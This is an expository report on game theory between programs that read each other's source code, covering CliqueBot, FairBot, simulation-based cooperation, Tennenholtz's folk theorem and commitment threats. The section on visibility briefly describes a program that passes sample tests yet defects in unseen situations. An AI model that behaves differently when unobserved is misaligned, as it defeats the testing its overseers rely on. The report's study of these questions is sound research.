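# Deterrence and punishment between programs that read each other's source code

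## How does repetition deter defection, and what changes when the game is played once by programs?

In game theory, deterring a player means keeping that player from making a move by ensuring that it leads to a worse payoff. In the standard account, two players meet repeatedly, so each can punish the other's cheating in a later round, and the expectation of punishment is often enough to prevent cheating. Since the 1980s, a smaller literature has studied players who meet only once and delegate their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A programmer can include a clause that punishes any opponent whose code fails some test. This report covers whether such a clause deters anyone and what disadvantages it has. Most of the vocabulary comes from the older theory of repeated games.

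### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Both literatures use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gives the例 of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other opens theirs. In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

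| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff is 5 and the sucker's payoff is 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each player 1. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each, slightly less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

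If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defection is better for Row whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Howard (1988) points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that defection is also the cautious choice, since a defector is sure of at least 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either one can gain 2 by defecting instead, so cooperation breaks down even when both know it would leave them better off.

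### Retaliation in the repeated game

Repetition alone does not deter defection. In *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, Rasmusen (2005) considers a game with a fixed number of rounds, say twenty. Both players defect in round 20 because they have no future cooperation to lose. Both know this in round 19, so nothing they do then can affect the next round, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Rasmusen shows that players defect in every round in every Nash equilibrium of the twenty-round game, so even threats they would be unwilling to carry out cannot sustain cooperation.

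The argument works only if there is a last round that the players can count back from. The usual way to remove the last round is to let the game go on indefinitely and weight the future by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a payoff in the next round counts for δ times the same payoff now. δ can stand for impatience, for the chance that there will be another round, or for both. If it stands for the chance of another round, that chance has to stay constant. Rasmusen contrasts a game with a constant probability of ending, which looks the same after any number of rounds as it did at the start, with a game that will end at some uncertain time before a known date. The game with the known date behaves like the twenty-round one.

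Two players who always cooperate each collect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A defector's total depends on how the other player retaliates.

Permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the grim strategy or grim trigger, is the simplest case. The player cooperates until somebody defects and from then on defects forever. Anyone who defects against it collects 5 once and then, at best, 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

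3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so the later rounds together must carry at least as much weight as the current one to deter defection.

Tit for tat is milder. It starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Someone who defects against it in every round fares exactly as against the grim strategy, which again gives a threshold of 1/2. But because tit for tat forgives, it leaves open another deviation: defect, accept one round of retaliation while cooperating, then defect again. The payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good as this when

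3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), the condition reduces to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. No other deviation needs checking, because tit for tat depends only on the other player's previous move. A player who has just defected always faces the same choice between defecting again and cooperating to restore the other's cooperation, so whichever is better the first time is better every time.

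Some values, in total discounted payoff to the player who is thinking of deviating:

| δ | Always cooperate | Defect forever, against either strategy | Alternate, against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At a discount factor of δ = 0.6, the grim strategy deters defection but tit for tat does not, because a punishment that stops after one round deters only a more patient opponent.

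### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies of this kind in two computer tournaments, using the payoffs in the table above. In the first, fifteen programs, including one that chose at random, played each other in pairs for 200 rounds. The second had 62 entries from six countries, and each game had about a one-in-300 chance of ending after each move, so nobody could plan for a last round. Tit for tat won both tournaments although, as Howard remarks, it can never outscore the opponent it is playing. It averaged 504 points a game in the first tournament, compared with the 600 a program gets when both sides cooperate in all 200 rounds.

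Permanent retaliation was also entered in the first tournament, and it scored lowest of all the programs that never defected first. In theory, it deters defection at a lower δ than tit for tat. But some of the other entries were bound to defect sooner or later, and permanent retaliation gave up all further cooperation with an opponent after one defection.

Excessive leniency also failed. A program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth. By then some contestants had written programs to detect lenient opponents, and one of these, TESTER, never defected twice in a row.

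Axelrod called a good strategy provocable, meaning that it responds to an "uncalled for" defection by the other player. The response may be late and uncertain, but there must be a real chance that it comes. Axelrod showed that a strategy that never defects first cannot be stable without this property, because an opponent could defect on a move where the strategy would not respond and keep the gain. He had begun the project believing that one should be slow to anger, and the value of provocability was among his biggest surprises. He did not define "uncalled for" precisely, but this does limited harm in a repeated game because the other player can observe the defection itself.

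When both players retaliate, an unprovoked defection can lower both their scores. In Axelrod's first tournament, an entry called JOSS played tit for tat but defected unprovoked about one time in ten. Against tit for tat, its first such defection set off a series of alternating reprisals, its second set off another, and from the twenty-fifth move on both programs always defected. They finished with 236 and 241 points. Later re-analysis of the tournament data suggests that tit for tat's success also owed a good deal to how Axelrod set up the contest, so the ranking supports answering defection in some way more strongly than it supports tit for tat in particular.

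### Off the path, and as low as a player can go

When two grim players meet, they always cooperate, so the game stays on path, meaning that everyone follows the equilibrium. The endless retaliation lies off path, in a part of the game that the players would reach only if one of them departed from the strategy. The threat of that retaliation deters defection, but a Nash equilibrium does not require that the player who is supposed to retaliate would then want to.

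Subgame perfection adds the requirement that a strategy remain a best response at every point the game could reach, including after a deviation. The grim strategy meets this requirement because, once both players are going to defect forever, defecting is each player's best reply to the other.

Tit for tat fails because a player can sometimes do better by not carrying out the punishment. Suppose Row defects once and both players then follow tit for tat. Column retaliates while Row cooperates, then Row retaliates while Column cooperates, and they alternate like this forever. From the first reprisal on, Column collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, the same payoffs that tempted the alternating deviator. If Column overlooked the defection, it would collect 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 2/3, the same range in which tit for tat deters. At exactly 2/3 Column is indifferent, but the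 strategy still fails, because after a round in which both players defected, either would do better to cooperate than to keep copying the other. Rasmusen likewise finds tit for tat "almost never perfect" in the game without discounting.

The harshest punishment the others can impose on a player is to hold that player to their minimax value, the lowest payoff they can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best reply is to defect as well. Tennenholtz calls the same quantity the threat point.

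The punisher sometimes has to randomise to push the other player's payoff that low. Rasmusen gives a game in which Row has three moves and Column has two. If Column plays either move for certain, Row has a reply worth 1, but if Column tosses a fair coin to choose, Row can get at most 0.

A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least the player's minimax value. No equilibrium can give a player less, since the player could always secure that value by responding well to whatever the others do. The folk theorem for repeated games is close to the converse. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain practically any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimax value, using subgame perfect strategies (with three or more players, a further technical condition is needed). These outcomes include steady cooperation, but also many lopsided or wasteful arrangements.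 Rasmusen concludes that we learn almost nothing from showing that some behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of such a game.

The theorem works because, with unlimited time ahead, one player can always be made willing to punish another "for the sake of a better future", as Rasmusen puts it, even when punishing hurts the punisher now. Later rounds deter the would-be defector and also reward the player who punishes.

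### Programs as players

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could observe only each other's moves. Howard notes that one of them used its opponent's first 56 moves to try to find out whether it was playing its own twin. Howard's paper describes an imaginary tournament in which each program instead receives the full text of its opponent as data. The players are masked so that nobody can tell whether two of them have met before. Howard credits the idea to the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, here the text of a program.

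Howard wanted partly to make sense of an argument, in circulation since the 1960s, that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reason alike, will therefore choose alike, and so should both cooperate. The argument is murky when applied to people, because it seems to make one player's choice cause the other's, but for programs it can be restated as a comparison of their source code.

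The general set-up is now called a program game, or, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), an open-source game. It starts from an ordinary one-shot game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program, which receives the source code of the others as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. The actions take effect simultaneously, and the players collect the payoffs in the table. The game changes because the programs can read each other. Delegation to a program makes no difference on its own, as Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, because a player choosing between a program that cooperates and one that defects is still choosing between cooperating and defecting.

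A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. In symbols, programs p₁, …, pₙ form one if no player i has an alternative program p′ᵢ for which

Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′ᵢ, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ),

where Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff from the actions that the programs output. The old equilibria survive the change. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that one can replace each action in a pure equilibrium of the underlying game with a constant program, one that ignores its input and always plays that action, and the result is a program equilibrium. Two programs that defect unconditionally are therefore in equilibrium with each other. Whatever source code adds, it adds alongside mutual defection.

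Several people came up with this set-up separately. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces it to R. P. McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. McAfee's article was unpublished, and Howard learned of it only as his own paper was about to go to print. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 and proved a folk theorem for one-shot games between programs. According to Oesterheld, the early papers all arrived at the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, since nicknamed CliqueBot, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else.

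Tennenholtz builds the idea on an observation he credits to John von Neumann, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. This gives a definite meaning to "I will cooperate if you will", a promise that is hard to state properly in a one-shot game. Thomas Schelling was already recommending commitment to a conditional choice in 1956, but each person's action would have to wait for the other's. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with two people planning a holiday. If one will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no outcome fits both rules. If each will go exactly when the other does, two outcomes fit, and the rules don't select between them. In their basic model, Bastianello and Ismail get round this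 by giving players the worst payoff in the game when their rules do not determine an outcome.

Programs avoid this circularity to the extent that they respond to the opponent's code, which already exists when they run, rather than to its action, which does not. The circularity returns if they try to work out each other's actions, because two programs that each simulate the other never finish. Howard deals with this by requiring an answer within a fixed number of steps. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program written in it stops.

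Every threat in the repeated game was to punish a defection in a later round. Grim and tit-for-tat players differ in how long they punish, but both need at least one more round to begin, and the players in the folk theorem need many. In a program game, the programs act simultaneously and receive their payoffs at once. By the time anyone could observe a defection, the defector already has the payoff of 5, and there is no later round in which to withhold cooperation.

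## How can a program punish an opponent in the same round?

A program can punish a defection in the same round by responding to the opponent's code. If it finds something wrong in that code, it can defect at the same time as the opponent, so the opponent never collects the temptation payoff of 5.

### CliqueBot

CliqueBot is the simplest program of this kind, and it fits in four lines.

```
1  if the opponent's source code is identical to this program's source code:
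2      cooperate
3  otherwise:
4      defect
```

Line 1 compares the two programs as text, character by character. Tennenholtz's programming language gives every program access to both files, so the test is just whether P₁ = P₂. If a program receives only its opponent's code, its author can write it as a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself.

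If both authors submit CliqueBot, the test succeeds in each program, so both cooperate on line 2 and each author gets 3. If Row submits CliqueBot and Column submits anything else, the test fails and Row's program defects on line 4. Column then gets 1 if its program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and q on average if it defects with probability q. Column therefore gets at most 1, compared with 3 for submitting CliqueBot. The same reasoning applies to Row, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

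This argument uses no discount factor. Column gains nothing at any point by deviating against CliqueBot, however impatient Column is.

The size of the temptation payoff also doesn't affect whether CliqueBot deters defection. If that payoff were 101 instead of 5, the grim strategy would deter only players with a discount factor of at least 0.98. An author facing CliqueBot would still get 3 for submitting a copy of it and at most 1 for submitting anything else.

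Lines 3 and 4 are the punishment clause, which applies if the opponent's text differs at all from the program's own. This test is fragile, since one extra space triggers the punishment and even a program that always cooperates gets 0. But it gives the other author a strong reason to submit an exact copy, which cooperates.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the timing is odd. The owner of a cooperating program benefits because the opponent has read the code and responded to it, and the opponent reads it before the program outputs its decision. In the repeated game, the benefit of cooperating comes after the decision.

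### Tennenholtz's construction for any number of players

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the only way to punish is to defect. In other games, the right punishment can depend on who deviated, and carrying it out can require several players.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* contains a three-player game that shows both features. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3 units, or defect, which gives the defector 8 units and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the other two alone or transfer 3 units from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, each player gets 6 units.

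If nobody reacts, player 2 can raise its payoff from 6 to 11 by defecting. It still gets 8 if only player 1 reacts, by taking 3 units, or if only player 3 reacts, by defecting, so neither punishment is enough alone. If both react, player 2 gets at most 5, which is its minimax value and less than the 6 it gets without defecting.

Each program therefore needs to contain its own part in every punishment. Tennenholtz's program does this as follows.

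1. It stores the agreed strategy of each of the n players.
2. For every player i and every other player j, it stores the strategy that j should play to help hold i down to i's minimax value.
3. It goes through the players in order. If the text of player i's program differs from its own text, it plays its own part in punishing i and stops.
4. If it finds no difference, it plays its own part of the agreement.

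For the three-player game the program stores nine strategies.

| What the comparison finds | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 3 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Leave both alone | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Player 1's text differs | – | Defect | Defect |
| Player 2's text differs | Take from player 2 | – | Defect |
| Player 3's text differs | Take from player 3 | Defect | – |

All the players submit the same text, but their programs do different things because each one uses its player's number to look up the right column. If two players deviate at once, the remaining programs punish the one with the lower number. This rule is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the result, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one player deviating at a time.

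Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Payoffs are feasible here if some combination of strategies produces them, with each player randomising independently.

One half of the proof follows directly from the program. Suppose every player submits the program with the same agreed strategies stored in it, where these can be any strategies that give every player at least their minimax value. The programs find that their texts match, so the players get the agreed payoffs. Now suppose player i alone submits a different text. Every other program detects the difference and plays its part in punishing i. By definition, the punishment strategies hold i to at most the minimax value, whatever i's program does. The agreement gave i at least that much, so i gains nothing by deviating.

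No program equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax value. Tennenholtz does not spell this out, and the argument has to allow for the other programs reading the player's new program and reacting to it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a two-player game always has a random mix of actions that guarantees the minimax value however the opponent reacts. A player who was getting less could therefore do better by submitting a program that ignores its input and plays that mix.

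With three or more players, the most a player can guarantee may be less than the minimax value. But programs that can only check whether texts are equal, as in Tennenholtz's examples, react the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. The player can work out this reaction and submit a non-matching program that plays the best action against it. This earns at least the minimax value, so no equilibrium can give the player less.

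The theorem has no condition on how patient the players are. It also covers payoffs exactly equal to the minimax value, whereas the repeated-game version requires each player to get more than that.

It permits just as many unattractive outcomes, though. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because submitting any other program would earn at most 1. The second could cooperate as little as one time in three, which would leave the first with exactly 1. So players can use a punishment clause to enforce a lopsided bargain as well as to deter defection.

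### FairBot: testing behaviour by proof

CliqueBot and Tennenholtz's program both require programmers to agree on an exact text. Other programs test what the opponent will do, regardless of how its code is written.

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced under that name, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to state and prove facts about programs.

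If an opponent defects against FairBot, and the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot can't find a proof that the opponent cooperates. It therefore defects, and the opponent gets 1. This means FairBot never gets the sucker's payoff, which Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable. To get more than 1, an opponent has to cooperate in a way that FairBot can prove, and then it gets 3. Both payoffs are the same as against CliqueBot, and the deterrent again doesn't depend on patience.

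A search through all possible proofs might never end, so Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of at most k characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for this search, which goes through every string of characters up to the limit in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. This would be far too slow in practice, but the code defines the program exactly. If k is too small, the program defects even against an opponent that always cooperates, because the proof that the opponent cooperates does not fit within the limit.

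Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided that k is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it looks as if both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists were asked without hints what the two programs would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if the axioms prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then they also prove S itself. This is surprising because the sentence seems safe to accept for any S. The axioms cannot prove it for every S, since that would amount to proving their own reliability.

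Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies Löb's theorem to the statement S, "both FairBots cooperate". Given the code of the two programs, if a proof of S exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, which makes S true. So the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", and by Löb's theorem they prove S. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

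Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which programs that have to stop can use. The two programs can have different limits. The 2026 paper *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* has since confirmed with a computer-checked proof that two such programs cooperate. How large the limit has to be is still an open question, and Levine lists it among the problems that mathematicians could usefully work on.

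It is essential that FairBot defects by default. Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other when the limit is large, because the argument about FairBot never uses the payoffs and so still holds with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses the same kind of swap to solve an open problem, showing that when FairBot meets the reverse program, FairBot defects and the reverse program cooperates.

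### εGroundedFairBot: testing behaviour by simulation

If a program is, say, a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove things about it but still possible to run it. The obvious approach is to simulate the opponent and copy its action, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by giving the program a small chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent.

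```
1  with probability ε:
2      cooperate
3  otherwise:
4      run the opponent's program against this one and output what it outputs
```

When two copies meet, one program may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of stopping at line 2, so the chain eventually ends. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1. The innermost run cooperates and every run outside it copies that action, so both programs always cooperate.

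Whether this program deters defection depends on ε. Consider any opponent at all. Faced with this particular text, it defects with some probability x. The real run and the simulated run make their random choices separately. εGroundedFairBot defects only if it runs a simulation and the opponent defects in that simulation, which happens with probability (1 − ε)x. So it cooperates with probability

y = 1 − (1 − ε)x.

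When the opponent cooperates, it gets 3 with probability y and otherwise 0. When it defects, it gets 5 with probability y and otherwise 1. Its expected payoff is

(1 − x)·3y + x·[5y + (1 − y)] = 3y + xy + x.

Putting in the value of y gives

3 + (3ε − 1)x − (1 − ε)x².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the terms after the 3 can be positive, so the opponent does best with x = 0, which means always cooperating. If ε is above 1/3, the middle term is positive and outweighs the last one when x is small. Defecting occasionally then pays. Some values:

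| ε | Average number of simulations between two copies | Opponent always defects | Opponent's best x | Payoff at best x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 1/6 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 1/2 | 3.13 |

An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only when ε is above 1/2. So at ε = 0.4 the program deters constant defection but not occasional defection.

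Tit for tat has the same weakness. Substituting 1 − ε for δ turns its thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 into the limits of 1/2 and 1/3 for ε. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, discounted by δ. An opponent that occasionally defects against εGroundedFairBot gains 2 whenever it defects, and it loses 3 with probability 1 − ε through the simulation.

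*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes the nested simulations as a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each step. A program that simulates its opponent plays a later step than the simulated opponent, as if it had observed the previous round. A program cannot detect whether its current run is real or a simulation inside another run, just as a player in a repeated game of uncertain length cannot tell whether the current round is the last. The program therefore has to behave the same way in the real run as in a simulation that the other program might copy.

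Unlike δ, however, ε is a number the author writes into the program. An author can't do much about a rival's impatience in a repeated game, but in a program game the author can set ε low enough to deter the rival. Lowering ε makes the computation longer.

The temptation payoff still matters here, unlike with CliqueBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit for ε as 2/3, because its version of the game has a temptation payoff of 4. With a payoff of 5 the limit is 1/3, and with 6 no ε above zero would work. At 6, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average as much as two who always cooperated. With three or more players, there are further limits if the programs have no shared source of random numbers.

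### Who is deterred: the author or the program?

Critch and colleagues distinguish the game in which programmers choose programs from the game in which those programs choose actions. The two are easy to confuse. A punishment clause can deter a player in either game, but it does so differently in each.

If the authors submit their programs simultaneously, neither has seen the other's code when choosing, so a punishment clause can influence an author only through what that author expects the rival program to be. Suppose an author is choosing between FairBot and a program that always defects, and thinks the rival program is FairBot with probability q and otherwise a program that always cooperates. Submitting FairBot earns 3 in either case. Submitting the defector earns 1 against FairBot and 5 against the cooperator, which averages 5 − 4q. The threat therefore deters this author only if q is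 at least 1/2, regardless of how patient the author is.

The problem is simpler if one author submits first and the other can read that program before writing their own. Oesterheld tells Filan that the first author could then use the naive program that simulates the opponent and copies its move. The second author would see that this program would match whatever theirs did, and would write one that cooperates.

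An author cannot change a program after submitting it. A program that always defects will defect against CliqueBot and earn 1, no matter what CliqueBot's code contains. CliqueBot's threat can only work on authors, because a running program cannot turn into a copy of CliqueBot. FairBot tests the opponent's action, which a running program may still be able to choose.

Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may also assume that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 5. FairBot passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 3.

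PrudentBot thus treats the two opponents differently because only one of them has a punishment clause. In this sense, FairBot's threat deters PrudentBot at run time. PrudentBot's programmer also does not need to estimate q in the example above, since the program determines which opponent it faces from the source code. It averages 5 − 2q, which is at least as much as either of the other two programs would earn, whatever q is.

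In most cases, the programmer still has to guess which kind of test the rival program will use. Oesterheld (2022) shows that this guess matters less for programs that test behaviour. FairBot searches for proofs and εGroundedFairBot runs simulations, yet they cooperate with each other. When either one plays CliqueBot, both programs defect.

### What has to be visible and binding

These programs can punish only what they can observe. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies players who have only partial information about each other's programs. It considers what happens if each player can replace a program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The paper proves that the outcomes of pure equilibria, in which no player randomises between programs, are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's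 Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. One of the paper's examples is a program that others can test on sample inputs but cannot read. If the real situation is not among the samples, the player who submits the program can make it defect there without anyone noticing beforehand.

Players must also take the actions their programs output. Tennenholtz has a shared computer run all the programs, but he notes that it need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions. If it isn't, something else must make them take effect. If an author could submit CliqueBot and then override its output, the author would defect against a cooperating opponent and get a payoff of 5, as in the ordinary one-shot game. The repeated game doesn't require players to be bound to a strategy, but they must be willing to punish when the time comes.

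| | Repeated play | Program play |
|---|---|---|
| What each side observes | The other player's past actions | The other program's source code, before either program acts |
| When the punishment falls | In later rounds, after the defector has collected 5 | In the same round as the defection |
| Patience needed | δ of at least 1/2 for the grim strategy and 2/3 for tit for tat | None; for εGroundedFairBot, the author must choose an ε of at most 1/3 |
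| Assumption about enforcement | No outside enforcement; players carry out their own punishments | The code that the opponent reads is the code that runs, and its output takes effect |

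## Why would a program carry out a threat that hurts its owner?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that defects against a defector earns its owner 1 instead of 0, so the owner loses nothing by punishing. Tennenholtz's folk theorem also covers games in which a player can hold an opponent to the minimax value only at a loss. An opponent may doubt such a threat, because the player may choose to avoid the loss when the time comes.

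### A threat that a player would take back

The usual example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market where the incumbent has no competition. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either accommodate it, in which case each gets 1, or fight a price war, in which case each loses 1. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Incumbent accommodates any entry | Incumbent fights any entry |
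|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the incumbent announces that it will fight. An entrant that believes this stays out, since 0 is better than −1. The incumbent then gets 2 and has no reason to change a plan it never has to carry out, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the incumbent fights with probability f, entering is worth 1 − 2f on average, so any f of at least 1/2 keeps the entrant out.

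But if the entrant enters anyway, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by carrying out its threat, so it accommodates. An entrant that works this out in advance will enter. Game theorists call the incumbent's threat empty.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in the 1960s to exclude equilibria that rest on empty threats. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and fighting is not a best response in it, so in the only subgame perfect outcome the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. On this account, a threat is credible if the player who makes it will have an incentive to carry it out, as is the case with the grim strategy.

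### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling described another source of credibility. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits his 1956 essay on bargaining with first explaining how a party can gain by reducing its own freedom of choice. In the entry game, the incumbent could make accommodation impossible before the entrant decides, for instance by hiring an agent and giving it an irreversible instruction to fight. The entrant would then get 0 by staying out and −1 by entering, so it would stay out. The incumbent would get 2 because it had given up the option to accommodate, which it would have preferred after entry.

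This is compatible with subgame perfection. Once the incumbent has given up the choice, it has no decision left to make after entry, so Selten's test doesn't apply at that point. The test does apply to the incumbent's earlier decision to give up the choice, which passes because it earns the incumbent 2 instead of 1.

Submitting a program has the same effect. In the program version of the entry game, an author writes each firm's program. The entrant's program reads the incumbent's code and outputs "enter" or "stay out". The incumbent's program reads the entrant's code and outputs "accommodate" or "fight" as its response to any entry. AlwaysFight is an incumbent's program that ignores its input and outputs "fight".

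If the authors submit their programs simultaneously, each makes only one decision. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. One such equilibrium pairs AlwaysFight with a program that always stays out.

AlwaysFight would carry out its threat because its code never compares the payoff from accommodating (1) with the payoff from fighting (−1). Only the author makes that comparison, before submitting the program. An author who wants to deter entry has to leave it out of the code, because a program that calculated the best response to entry would output "accommodate", and an entrant's author who expected this would write a program that enters.

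### Weak dominance

An older objection to the threat does not depend on subgames. In the table above, accommodating earns the incumbent the same as fighting if the entrant stays out, and 2 more if the entrant comes in. Accommodating therefore weakly dominates fighting, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. An incumbent that sees any chance of entry should plan to accommodate.

This reasoning fails in the program game because the entrant's action can depend on what the incumbent's code would do. For example, an entrant program could be written to enter only if the incumbent's program accommodates it.

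| Entrant's program | Against AlwaysAccommodate | Against AlwaysFight |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Always enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Enter only if the incumbent accommodates | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Against the conditional program in the last row, AlwaysFight earns the incumbent 2 and AlwaysAccommodate earns 1, so AlwaysAccommodate no longer weakly dominates AlwaysFight.

No program weakly dominates AlwaysFight. An entrant's author could write a program that stays out if it reads the exact text of AlwaysFight and enters otherwise. AlwaysFight would earn 2 against this program, and every other program would earn at most 1. But the same argument works for any program the incumbent might submit, so weak dominance rules out none of them, however silly. The conditional program makes a better case for AlwaysFight because it is a best response to both of the incumbent's programs in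 the table, which gives an entrant's author a good reason to submit it.

Whether AlwaysFight is a good choice depends on which program the incumbent's author expects the entrant to run. Suppose the entrant runs the conditional program with probability c, and otherwise runs one that always enters. AlwaysFight then earns 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1 on average, and AlwaysAccommodate earns 1, so AlwaysFight is the better choice if c is above 2/3.

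### Whose threat prevails?

The entrant's author can also commit, by submitting a program that always enters. This program would enter even against AlwaysFight, losing 1 instead of getting 0 by staying out. The incumbent's best response is a program that accommodates it, which earns 1 instead of −1. A program that always enters and one that always accommodates therefore also form a program equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 each. Since both authors can commit equally well, the ability to commit does not determine which of them has to back down. If the entrant's author submits the program that always enters and the incumbent's author submits AlwaysFight, each loses 1 and neither can withdraw.

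If one author submits first and the other reads that program before choosing, the first can secure the outcome they prefer. The incumbent's author can get 2 by submitting AlwaysFight first, and the entrant's author can get 1 by first submitting the program that always enters. Submitting in turn also creates later decisions, so subgame perfection can again rule out some equilibria. This time it selects the outcome in which the first author's commitment succeeds.

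*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) gives an example in which one player commits early to escape the other's threat. Player I chooses left or right, and player II sees the choice and responds. Each payoff pair lists player I's payoff first.

| | II's first response | II's second response |
|---|---|---|
| **I goes left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **I goes right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

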